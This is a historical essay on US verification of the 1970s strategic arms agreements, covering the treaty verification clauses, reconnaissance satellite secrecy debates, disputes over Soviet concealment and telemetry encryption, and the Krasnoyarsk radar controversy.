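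Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who worked on the problem, later wrote that the main believers in the upgrade were "defense technologists", not intelligence analysts. In June 1970 Stevens was in Austria for the talks when, after much Soviet evasion, a Soviet official said that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually all the system's components. The CIA had been telling American officials the same thing for years. Stevens thought the admission largely settled the matter, although an adversary's assurance is weak evidence. But source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* show that the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, was still sending the White House his views on upgrades that July.

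The two kinds of missile differed mostly in performance. A photograph could show a launcher and a radar but not how well they would work against a warhead. Allen, by then a general, set out the problem in August 1972. Anyone carrying out such an upgrade would hide it. Telemetry might not help, because crews often fired operational air-defence missiles without it, and its absence would give the United States no reason to protest. Nuclear warhead storage sites might reveal an ABM, but only if analysts could reliably recognize them.

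The American delegation had therefore tried to shift attention from what a missile could do to how its owner tested it. In a statement of 7 April 1972, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), the delegation listed what the United States would consider testing in an ABM mode. A launcher would qualify if it fired an ABM interceptor. A missile would qualify if it flew against a target moving like a strategic warhead, took part in an ABM test at the same range, or climbed too high to be aimed at aircraft. A radar would qualify if it tracked a target moving like a strategic warhead during re-entry or took measurements during an ABM test.

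Sensors outside the country might detect these events. The statement was unilateral, so Moscow knew what Washington would treat as a violation but was not bound to agree. Allen thought the statement obliged the NRO to be able to detect such tests, because the United States had announced that it would base verification on detecting them. He noted that the Soviet Union was increasingly using techniques to avoid satellite detection.

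### The verification article, clause by clause

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement are the same apart from the name of the agreement. The first paragraph of each requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal". Neither text mentions satellites or provides for inspectors or a shared pool of data, so each government collects its own evidence and reaches its own judgment.

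The paragraph also requires each side to use its means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". This qualification matters because Soviet diplomats had argued ten years earlier that spying from orbit violated international law. The article implies that some NTM are lawful but doesn't specify whether satellite photography is among them.

In the second paragraph, each party promises not to interfere with the other's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The protection therefore depends on the legal qualification in paragraph 1. Perry saw a risk that the Soviet Union could later decide a particular device was an instrument of espionage and claim that the promise did not cover it.

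The third paragraph banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". A party broke this rule only if it hid something on purpose and this made it harder to check compliance with the agreement in question. A government could still hide a new tank or a chemical plant, and it had no duty to make its missiles easier to see.

A final sentence provides that the ban on concealment "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always worked on submarines under a roof could keep the roof. But the agreements do not describe the practices that were current in May 1972. A government that suspected a new cover would have to compare it with its own earlier photographs, and the other side could say that it had always worked that way. The American delegation had seen this danger, and six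 days before the signing it stressed the importance of Article V for submarines being fitted out or berthed. Disputes over what the exemption allowed began within a few years.

One of the agreed statements attached to the ABM Treaty goes further and exempts NTM from one of the treaty's limits. Outside the permitted places, the parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if the radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. But they allowed radars above this limit for tracking objects in space or for use as NTM. Whether a large radar was legal could therefore depend on its purpose, which might not be visible from orbit.

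Perry traces the phrase "national technical means" to talks on a nuclear test ban in 1961, when diplomats spoke of "existing means of detection", and credits the Soviet side with the word "technical". In 1968, American officials preparing for SALT wrote of "national means of verification". According to talking notes in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, this became "national technical means of verification" by tacit agreement. Perry observed that the added word could mean very little or a great deal. The term suited two governments that wanted to protect their satellites without discussing them.

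### How the two sides reached the wording

The United States was privately willing to give up on-site inspection before it officially stopped asking for it. Perry reports that by 1965 some American arms-control specialists thought they could check limits on launchers without on-site inspection. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested that the country rely on "our own unilateral capability". From July 1968 the government was privately prepared to do so, and in May 1969 an interagency committee approved a paper that called satellites the only feasible means of monitoring a strategic arms agreement. American diplomats still kept asking for inspection until 1970, when the Soviet side flatly rejected it.

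In the same year, the Soviet side distinguished acceptable "national means" from espionage and gave the U-2 flights as an example of espionage. Perry notes that the Americans never found out whether the Soviets objected to the flights through their airspace or to the detail in the photographs. If it was the detail, better satellites might one day have become unacceptable too. The American delegation did not press the question, perhaps because an answer could only have limited its freedom to act.

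The main elements of the article were in place by the end of 1970. Talks in Helsinki closed on 18 December after informal discussions of verification. Major Harold Coyle, an NRO officer, wrote afterwards that the Soviet position showed a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". He recorded implied understandings that neither side would interfere with national technical means or deliberately conceal anything in ways that departed from established building practice. The exemption for construction was therefore part of the bargain from early on. Coyle's memorandum gives only the American understanding of the talks, but the treaty text matches it closely.

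The Soviet Union wanted this protection even as it developed weapons that could threaten satellites, and it had carried out a series of anti-satellite tests that October. French newspapers then reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of this, but the reports worried NATO governments, which feared that a SALT agreement might contain no specific clause on non-interference.

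By July 1971 the talks were almost at a standstill, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Status of SALT* (1971). Nixon had directed the delegation to try to conclude an agreement on defensive systems first, then one on offensive systems within a set time. The verification article was kept despite the delay, and by early 1972 the remaining argument was about whether to add an explanation to it.

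The United States planned to read an interpretive statement on Article XII into the record. The statement repeated the article's first paragraph and added that the obligation would not require changes from "current operating practices and procedures" in the use of NTM. This would have let countries continue their existing satellite practices, just as the article let them continue existing practices at construction sites. The Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent when the Americans read the statement, but on 2 February 1972 it changed its mind. It said that if the Americans made the statement, it would reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation.

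That reply would not have denied that American practices were lawful, but it would have shown publicly that the two sides had not agreed to say so. The American agencies divided over what to do:

| Agency | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | A statement, agreed with the Soviet side, that current practices were legal |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | A formal statement for the record that current practices were legal |
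| State Department, CIA, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | No formal statement on legality |

In March, Coyle warned that without an interpretive statement, the Soviet Union might later challenge satellites or the American listening stations in third countries. The ground stations were perhaps more exposed, because they depended on the consent of host governments that Moscow could pressure. But a formal statement would invite questions about current practices, and the US government still kept its reconnaissance satellites officially secret.

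The statement the Americans had planned is not among those published with the ABM Treaty. The treaty protected existing construction practices explicitly, but existing reconnaissance practices only by implication. Still, the Soviet delegation seems to have come to take reconnaissance for granted. In April the Americans had listed both countries' ABM test ranges to prevent a misunderstanding. The Soviet delegation answered on 5 May that the treaty was clear enough and that national means made it possible to identify the existing ranges, thus using each side's ability to spy on the other as a reason to put less in writing.

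### The Standing Consultative Commission

A photograph of something odd rarely proves a violation. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The Interim Agreement used the same body. A government could ask there about a suspicious building before deciding whether to accuse the other side of cheating.

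The commission could also discuss unintended interference with NTM, so a country could complain about a disturbed sensor without alleging an attack. Either party could say what information it needed to be confident of compliance, but the other could decline to provide it.

The commission's work included agreeing on how to destroy or dismantle weapons above the limits. This mattered because a satellite can confirm that a launcher is gone only if the owner dismantles it in a way that is visible from above. The treaty gave the commission no power to rule on disputes and provided no outside judge. If talks failed, a party that thought its supreme interests were in danger could withdraw on six months' notice. Until the commission existed, the SALT delegations were to handle consultations when in session, and diplomats at other times.

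### HEXAGON and the cost of checking

To verify a freeze, a government has to be satisfied that nothing new has appeared anywhere in the other country. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history cited in The Space Review, they believed that CORONA would have photographed any new complex. This kind of conclusion depends more on wide and frequent coverage than on very fine detail.

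HEXAGON was designed to combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's sharpness. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled it to save money. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, objected, and Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan for SALT, quickly produced a series of papers in its defence. He pointed out that the American proposals for the talks all relied on HEXAGON's large-scale search photography. Other studies had found that problems with the rival programme, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, would blur its very detailed pictures. Nixon restored HEXAGON and cancelled the laboratory. When the Budget Bureau tried again to cancel HEXAGON in November, intelligence officials agreed that they needed it more than ever because the talks had begun.

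The NRO then estimated what monitoring would cost, averaging its figures over five years. It planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. In the worst case, SALT would require six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The additional HEXAGONs would search built-up areas twice every six months for mobile ABM launchers, and the additional GAMBITs would photograph naval weapons every two months. The NRO also expected to need one to four more a year of the small satellites that recorded signals from Soviet ABM systems, at a cost of $8 million to $28 million.

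NRO officers thought the negotiators expected too much of satellites. In January 1971 one wrote that Coyle, who represented the office in the discussions, needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". The next month Coyle complained that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could verify. His office asked for a formal consulting role with the working group of the Verification Panel. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the White House had created the panel in July 1969 to judge whether the United States could monitor an agreement. The NRO's warnings carry some weight because an agency looking for money would have had reason to promise more.

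In April 1972 the NRO simulated several years of HEXAGON and GAMBIT missions on a computer, assuming no satellite launches beyond those already planned. It found that in some circumstances monitoring the treaty might reduce coverage of other targets. A failed launch could also leave a gap in coverage. In the month the treaty was signed, officials concluded that if the third HEXAGON mission failed or was badly delayed, the best substitute would be to move a GAMBIT launch from August to July.

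The worst case did not happen. The NRO launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two in 1975. The Space Review infers that the satellites had become so capable that fewer were needed. The ABM Treaty also made verification easier by banning mobile ABM launchers and permitting each side only a few sites. A new ABM site would have been fairly easy to find. Secret improvements to existing missiles would have been harder to detect, and the falling number of launches doesn't show that the NRO could detect them.

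In Perry's later account, the United States assumed that NTM could provide conclusive evidence of a violation and that the Soviet Union could not hide an expansion of its forces for long enough to upset the military balance. It also assumed that Moscow would not seriously try to cheat as long as it believed both of these things. On this view, the satellites deterred cheating partly through their reputation, which gave American officials a reason to keep the satellites' weaknesses secret from the Soviet Union even while the NRO was trying to explain those weaknesses to negotiators at home.

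The treaty did little to change what the satellites looked at. In October 1972 Coyle wrote that the United States would collect intelligence mainly on the weapons that threatened it, "whether covered by treaty or not". American intelligence still had to find MIRVs, for example, although the agreements left them out. The NRO's budget also stayed roughly flat until the late 1970s, when its director, Hans Mark, won approval for large new programmes by arguing that they were essential for SALT verification.

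## Treaties that relied on officially secret satellites, 1968 to 1978

When President Nixon sent the 1972 agreements to Congress, his administration had to persuade legislators that the United States would detect Soviet cheating. The evidence would come mainly from reconnaissance satellites that the United States did not admit it had. Under the secrecy policy of July 1962, officials could not confirm what newspapers printed about "spy satellites", although Moscow had known about them for a decade. *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, a Defense Department draft by Tucker, McLucas and colleagues from about May 1972, noted that the government did not tell even most of its employees with ordinary security clearances about the satellites.

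Officials argued for ten years about whether to admit that the United States operated such satellites, even without giving any details. They called this bare admission the "fact of".

### The State Department's proposal

On 9 September 1968, as Washington prepared for arms talks, the diplomat Charles Bohlen circulated a State Department draft to the NSAM 156 committee, the interagency group on satellite policy. The draft proposed "maximum, or if necessary, exclusive reliance on national means of verification". It defined these means as all types of observation satellites, plus any other surveillance a country or its allies could carry out from outside the other side's territory and waters.

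The National Reconnaissance Office's *Background Material for August 7 ExCom* (1969) summarizes the plan. American negotiators would tell the Soviet side that national means included reconnaissance satellites, and would assume that neither country would impede the other's satellites. The government would brief Congress on what the satellites could verify and give NATO a more general account. It would lower the classification of the satellites' existence from Top Secret to Secret but keep the tighter controls on photographs and capabilities. It would say little to the press at first, while preparing to acknowledge the satellites publicly eventually.

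Major General James Stewart, vice director of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory programme, wrote that the draft "literally terrifies me". In notes released by the National Reconnaissance Office (1968), he argued that the United States depended on satellites more than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union could learn about American forces from Congress, journals and travel, while American satellites had found every known or suspected Soviet ICBM launch site. Moscow would lose little if a public quarrel led to limits on satellites, and Stewart thought that even a secret admission would let Soviet leaders start that quarrel whenever they liked. He was not reassured by a promise of non-interference, because if Moscow broke it, the United States would be blind and could only withdraw from the agreement.

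He wanted the United States to propose United Nations inspectors, then mutual inspection, and finally a "pact of honor" with no agreed checks. In each case, the United States would keep watching secretly from orbit. This would have kept the satellites secret, but it is hard to see how any administration could have defended such a pact with Moscow before the Senate.

The United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, refused on 13 September to change the classification. Two weeks later the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency issued a weaker version of the plan, which let delegates mention "information-gathering satellites" without defining them further and limited congressional briefings to selected members. In May 1969 an interagency committee approved a paper on satellites with nearly the same text. According to the National Reconnaissance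 Office's *Talking Notes for NSAM 156 Committee Working Group Meeting*, the paper authorized the delegation to state at the talks that national means included these satellites. American diplomats were still forbidden to tell the American public this.

That July, the director of central intelligence issued guidance telling American negotiators to let the Soviet side speak first about Soviet weapons. They could refer to American intelligence only if Moscow surely knew they had it, as with photographs of military parades.

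### The NRO's objections

The NRO thought the people planning the talks had overlooked the dangers of disclosure. In an August 1969 paper for the committee that supervised the satellite programme, it pointed out that the United States could not take back an admission that it used spy satellites. It also predicted that the admission would create pressure for more, so that the path from the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance to total revelation would be "very short and swift". The NRO argued that talking about satellites would reveal how heavily the United States relied on them. Moscow could then make Washington choose between the talks and espionage, and would have new reasons to hide sensitive sites and develop ways to disable satellites.

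The paper gave equal weight to how other countries might react. Most governments knew that satellites passed overhead and said nothing. A public admission would force each of them to decide whether it could stay silent without compromising its sovereignty and prestige, and many neutral states might announce that they no longer permitted the flights. Moscow could negotiate politely while encouraging one of them to protest. Friendly governments might feel that Washington had bargained with a common adversary without their knowledge.

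A government can end its silence about its satellites at any time but cannot restore it, which is a sound reason to wait. But this argument applies equally well in every year, and NRO officials used it again in 1972.

### An open satellite or an undefined term

In May 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had suggested that the United States get around the problem by developing an open satellite solely to check an arms agreement. The NRO's paper described three ways of doing this: the United States and the Soviet Union could build and run one satellite together, cooperate as they did with weather satellites, or each build their own. The secret satellites would keep flying. If one of them photographed a violation, the open satellite would give the United States a public basis for raising it. If the Soviet Union rejected the idea, the secret programme would not be harmed.

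An open satellite with a camera good enough to satisfy the Senate would have revealed much about what American cameras could do, but one with a poor camera would have missed violations that only the secret satellites could see. NRO staff accepted that the open satellite had some advantages as a credible means of verification, but thought it politically dangerous to propose and too early to discuss in depth. When NASA wanted to reopen the question in about 1971, the NRO argued in its talking notes that an early agreement would leave no time to develop such a satellite. It also opposed using a "white", or publicly acknowledged, satellite to get the treaty through Congress.

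The NRO also suggested leaving "national means of verification" undefined. The delegation would say that the United States was prepared to rely on its own capabilities as far as practicable, and would decline to elaborate. The two governments did something close to this. The approach needed no new hardware and no decision on secrecy, and if the talks collapsed, the United States would have revealed nothing. The phrase also covered the ground stations and other secret sources that verification would need, which an agreed definition might have exposed or left out. The NRO expected Moscow to accept the phrase for similar reasons.

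Its paper acknowledged one disadvantage, which was that the administration would have to reveal some details once it had an agreement to put before NATO and the Senate. The undefined term was chosen partly because it postponed a decision the agencies disagreed about.

### Laird, Kissinger and the hypothetical satellite

By November 1971 the agencies seemed close to settling whether to acknowledge the satellites. A working group of the NSAM 156 committee recommended declassifying the fact that the United States used satellites for reconnaissance, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *156 Committee Recommendations* (1971). Spokesmen would say that national technical means included information-gathering satellites and were adequate, but would give no further details. The group also wanted the government to consider telling Moscow beforehand and getting its acceptance.

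John McLucas, the NRO's director, had supported admitting that the satellites existed because the CIA favoured it. In February 1972, after Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, voiced second thoughts, McLucas's staff prepared a letter withdrawing that support (National Reconnaissance Office, *Letter to Ambassador Johnson on "Fact Of"*, 1972). They conceded that the secrecy rule could look foolish if its purpose was to hide the satellites' existence, but argued that it still discouraged officials from talking loosely about what the satellites could do. They also argued that a bare admission would not satisfy people who doubted that the United States could verify an agreement. Details might satisfy them, but would also help the Soviet Union devise countermeasures. This was a better case for silence than the predictions of foreign outrage, because it rested on how officials and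 sceptics at home were likely to behave.

Tucker and colleagues also worried that admitting to satellite reconnaissance might weaken its legal protection. The verification article protected only means that accorded with international law, and an admission might provoke other countries into campaigning to declare satellite reconnaissance illegal.

*Joint Paper on Disclosure* (Naka, 1972) granted that admitting to the satellites would make life easier for government spokesmen, might help the world accept reconnaissance as legitimate, and might draw attention away from other secret sources. Naka, McLucas's deputy, still recommended silence unless the agreements were in serious and lasting danger of not being ratified.

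The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, disagreed with them. On 8 June he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the existence of the satellites was "widely known" and that acknowledging it would "make credible our assurance" that the United States could verify the agreements without on-site inspection. *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reproduces Laird's memorandum and one from two of Kissinger's aides, who recommended against an announcement. Kissinger took the aides' advice, although the State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had all agreed with Laird.

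National Reconnaissance Office staff called the outcome "unexpected but not unwelcomed" in *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972). They did not know Kissinger's reasons but guessed that he saw no real benefit for ratification and did not want to risk the reactions of Moscow and third countries. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty that August, so the administration did not need the admission for ratification.

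Nixon had come close to acknowledging the satellites in his public message sending the agreements to Congress. It said that the promise of non-interference would, "for example, prohibit interference with a satellite in orbit used for verification". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded officials to remove the example, but the National Security Council staff put it back. When the chiefs asked what the example implied, the staff told them to regard the satellite as hypothetical. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972), Helms quoted the sentence to the intelligence agencies and reminded them that the secrecy rules still applied in full.

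### From Colby's appeal to Carter's announcement

By January 1974 both McLucas and Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had asked for a review of national space policy, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSAM 156 Committee Review* (1974). That month an intelligence working group recommended keeping the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance secret. In August William Colby, by then director of central intelligence, asked Kissinger for a presidential ruling and argued for declassification. He wrote that officials who faced public questions about verification had to break the security rules or look unresponsive. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wrote to Colby the next day that there was little to gain and much to lose from declassification, and the secrecy continued.

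In 1976 two studies of the question reached different conclusions. One recommended acknowledging signals intelligence satellites as well as photographic ones. By then, US satellites in high orbits could intercept communications and missile telemetry. Lew Allen, who had moved from the NRO to head the National Security Agency, complained that a paper on the subject would reveal these satellites to officials not cleared to know about them.

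President Jimmy Carter's administration was negotiating SALT II and expected a fight over verification. In August 1978 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged Carter to acknowledge the satellites publicly. Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, said the admission was meant for people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". Some officials thought it would persuade nobody unless the government also released photographs, but the State Department decided that releasing them needed much more study.

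Carter approved the admission on 21 September. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, worried that it might complicate the trial of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11 photographic satellite, but the Justice Department did not share his concern. Officials planned how to notify Moscow and the allies and drafted answers to 31 likely questions. In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October, Carter acknowledged that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites, but the photographs and the signals-intelligence satellites stayed secret.

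### How the predictions turned out

Two weeks later the State Department reported on reactions in Congress, the American public, the Soviet Union, allied countries, the foreign press and the United Nations. According to Richelson's summary, the harm that some officials had feared did not occur. A CIA memorandum in November also noted no adverse reaction, but it drew on the State Department's report, so it adds little independent support. The State Department had pushed for the admission, which may have influenced its report, and two weeks was too short to detect a slow change in Soviet behaviour. But neutral governments that felt forced to protest would have had time to do so.

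The NRO may still have been right in 1969, because an announcement before the 1972 agreements might have met a worse reception than the 1978 announcement did. By 1978 the superpowers had promised by treaty not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and governments had lived with the satellites for nine more years.

Carter's limited admission stayed limited for years, contrary to the NRO's prediction of total revelation. The government first acknowledged in 1987 that its satellites could deliver images in near real time. It kept the NRO's existence secret until 18 September 1992, according to the National Security Archive's *Out of the Black* (2008), and did not acknowledge signals intelligence from space until 1996. A spy had passed the KH-11 manual to Moscow, a much more damaging disclosure than Carter's, while the government was still officially silent about its satellites.

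The fear of countermeasures is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons and tried to avoid detection from orbit even while Washington admitted nothing, but an earlier admission could have encouraged more of both.

Admitting that the satellites existed did not relieve public concern about SALT, which supporters of disclosure had expected to be its main benefit. The CIA had predicted this, and its November memorandum found that the prediction was right. Tucker and colleagues had given a plausible reason in 1972, which was that everyone who mattered already knew or assumed that the satellites existed. Sceptics wanted to know how much the satellites could miss, and Carter's speech did not address that.

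### What the ambiguity bought and cost

The undefined term protected Soviet satellites without requiring the Soviet government to tell its people that it had accepted American photography of their country. Tucker and colleagues thought that an open American statement would have exposed Soviet leaders to pressure from their military, their security services and their allies. This was an American guess, but it fits Moscow's refusal in February 1972 to leave an American interpretation of the verification article unanswered. Leaving the term undefined also meant that Moscow had no agreed list of permitted sensors to cite if it objected to an American device.

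The United States obtained a promise of non-interference that could cover satellites and listening stations it did not have to name. This secrecy caused problems mostly at home, where members of Congress without clearance had to trust the administration's assurances and officials had to avoid answering questions whose answers were in the newspapers.

Secrecy also made the promise harder to enforce. The Space Review describes how a Soviet ABM radar near Moscow once illuminated an American signals intelligence satellite in low orbit. The United States could have treated this as interference. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO did not want Moscow to learn that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

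## Disputes over concealment and interference after 1972

From 1973, American and Soviet commissioners discussed complaints about compliance at the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. They met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that this secrecy helped make the exchanges "rather candid and direct". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains his testimony and a State Department account of the questions each side had raised. Several of these disputes ended when one government changed what it was doing without admitting a violation.

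### Shelters, nets and test ranges

During 1974 the Soviet Union hid much more of its work on strategic weapons. The State Department thought the concealment had not yet prevented verification but could if it kept spreading. American officials complained, and by early 1975 their analysts had concluded that the spread had stopped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) credits the complaint for this, but the committee expected Moscow to continue nearly all the concealment it already practised.

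Perry (1977) gave a less reassuring account in *Breakout Warning*, a top-secret report for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wrote that Soviet concealment and deception expanded between 1973 and 1976, and took this as a sign that Moscow now understood how good American satellites were. His account and the State Department's may cover different things, since the State Department was describing only strategic weapons programmes. It was also writing for the public, whose support it wanted for a new treaty.

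The Soviet Union also objected to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos. The crews had long used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather while they worked. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, each of which stayed in place for between ten days and four weeks. Soviet officials called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters only kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. Moscow was still not satisfied, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using them. The 1972 exemption for "current" construction practices hardly covered the larger shelters, because they came into use after it was agreed.

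In early 1977 the United States objected to a large net that Soviet crews had spread over a test silo, because it could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply, and later removed the net.

Another dispute arose because the Soviet Union refused in May 1972 to confirm an American list of ABM test ranges. In October 1975 a new ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which the list did not include. The treaty allowed test equipment only at existing ranges or at new ones that both sides had agreed on. Soviet officials said that Kamchatka had already been a range in 1972, and an older radar there gave this claim some support. They eventually confirmed that the Soviet Union had two ABM ranges, Kamchatka and Sary Shagan. The State Department did not think the new radar was strategically important, so the ambiguity did little harm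 in this case.

### What encrypted telemetry hid

The telemetry from a test missile includes its acceleration, fuel flow and engine pressure. A foreign listener who works out which channel carries which measurement can estimate the missile's mass. The rate of fuel flow and the speed of the exhaust give the thrust, and dividing the thrust by the acceleration measured on board gives the mass at that moment. The same calculation near the end of the last stage's burn helps to estimate the throw-weight. Small changes in motion can also show the missile aiming and releasing its warheads.

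SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, made these details important. It allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky*, an existing missile would count as new if its key characteristics changed by more than 5 per cent. The treaty also limited how many warhead releases, real or simulated, a missile could make in a test. The limit for the Soviet SS-18 was ten. A satellite photograph of a silo could not show whether a test had stayed within that limit.

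The Soviet Union encrypted some telemetry before SALT II. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), written by a critic of the talks, cites a charge that Moscow had encoded test data from the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. American analysts reportedly decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel might have given it intercontinental range. The State Department answered in 1979 that there was no evidence of such a modification.

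It also found that encryption had not breached the Interim Agreement, because it had not impeded verification. This reading was reasonable, since the agreement mainly limited launchers, which satellites could count. Moscow had ordinary military reasons to hide how its missiles performed, and its negotiators at first maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, a position that SALT II made much harder to defend.

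### The encryption rule in SALT II

In July 1978 the Soviet Union encoded much of the telemetry from an SS-18 test, and encryption became a serious issue in the talks. The United States sought a ban that autumn but did not get one. In December the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva. On 21 December, while they were meeting, the Soviet Union encoded telemetry from another SS-18 test.

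Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, reported the next day that Gromyko seemed ready to accept a ban on withholding telemetry when doing so impeded verification. But Gromyko had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification. On 23 December Vance told him that the encryption used on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. According to Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Gromyko did not contradict this and said he would recommend the revised language to the Politburo. Carter wrote on the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

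The final rule is a common understanding attached to Article XV of the treaty. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side may transmit telemetry by any method, including in code, but may not deliberately deny it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". A government could therefore encrypt measurements unrelated to the treaty's limits, but had to keep readable any that the other side needed to check compliance with those limits.

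The understanding does not specify which measurements those are. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, reported that some American officials feared this omission would let Moscow keep hiding important information about new missiles. The administration tried to clarify the rule by telling Moscow that the test of 21 December was an example of what it would forbid. Some officials thought Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, had exaggerated the value of telemetry and so made a treaty harder to reach.

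Listing the necessary measurements would have made the rule clearer, but it would also have revealed to the Soviet Union what American listening posts could receive. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and opposed the treaty, called the provision a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

This difficulty became obvious in the 1980s, when American officials complained about encryption in tests of the SS-25, a new Soviet ICBM. A Soviet commissioner reportedly denied hiding data and added that neither side was strictly bound by SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. He also asked the Americans to specify what information they could not pick up, and they refused. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* put the encrypted share of the SS-25's test data at more than 90 per cent. The foundation opposed the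 agreements, but the United States also formally complained about heavy encryption. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Ronald Reagan cited it when he abandoned SALT II in 1986.

### The listening posts in Iran

In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran after the revolution there. The posts had been well placed to pick up signals from missiles soon after launch from the main Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. They had depended on the consent of a third country's government, which the revolution overthrew. The promise of non-interference did not protect against this loss, because the Soviet Union had not interfered with the posts.

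The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, cited reports that Turner expected it to take five years to make up for the loss. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, agreed that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but thought the United States could regain enough monitoring capability in about a year to verify SALT II. He argued in a statement printed in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979) that each new ICBM would need about 20 test flights over several years, so American sensors could miss some and still build up a picture of the missile. This is a good answer to the fear that Moscow could develop a forbidden missile unnoticed, but a weaker one for rules that a single test could break, such as the limit on releases. The United States later replaced part of the lost coverage with stations in western China, which again depended on a host government.

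In October 1979 the Senate intelligence committee reported high or fairly high confidence that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits. It had high to moderate confidence for most of the limits on missile performance, but low confidence for a few provisions. The committee concluded that the treaty would still help American monitoring, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. According to the White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), these findings confirmed that the treaty was "adequately verifiable". But the committee had judged only how well the United States could monitor the treaty. The Senate never voted on ratification.

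### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the country's edge and face outward, to keep them from supporting a nationwide missile defence. This one was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced away from it, north-east across several thousand kilometres of Soviet territory.

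Soviet officials invoked the treaty's exemption for large radars that track objects in space. The United States had made similar arguments. When Moscow asked about an American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, in 1975, Washington answered that the radar served as national technical means (NTM) and was used for space tracking and early warning. In 1978 Moscow questioned two new radars in Massachusetts and California, and the Americans said these were for early warning, with space tracking as a secondary role. But those two radars stood near the coast and faced outward.

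The Krasnoyarsk radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, and its position and direction were better suited to filling a gap in their coverage than to tracking objects in space. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he said that it was one. Moscow maintained that the radar was for space tracking and accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernizing early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain. The Standing Consultative Commission did not settle the dispute, which depended on the radar's purpose.

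In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the House of Representatives, along with staff and a journalist, walk through the unfinished radar station and take photographs. They found poor workmanship, no radar electronics, and none of the protection against nuclear blast they would have expected in a radar meant to direct a battle. The legislators concluded that the radar was probably not for missile defence, and that it was not yet a violation because it was not yet operating. Good physical evidence supported the first conclusion, but the second was weaker because a country that must wait until a radar is working before calling it a violation loses most of the warning the siting rule was meant to provide.

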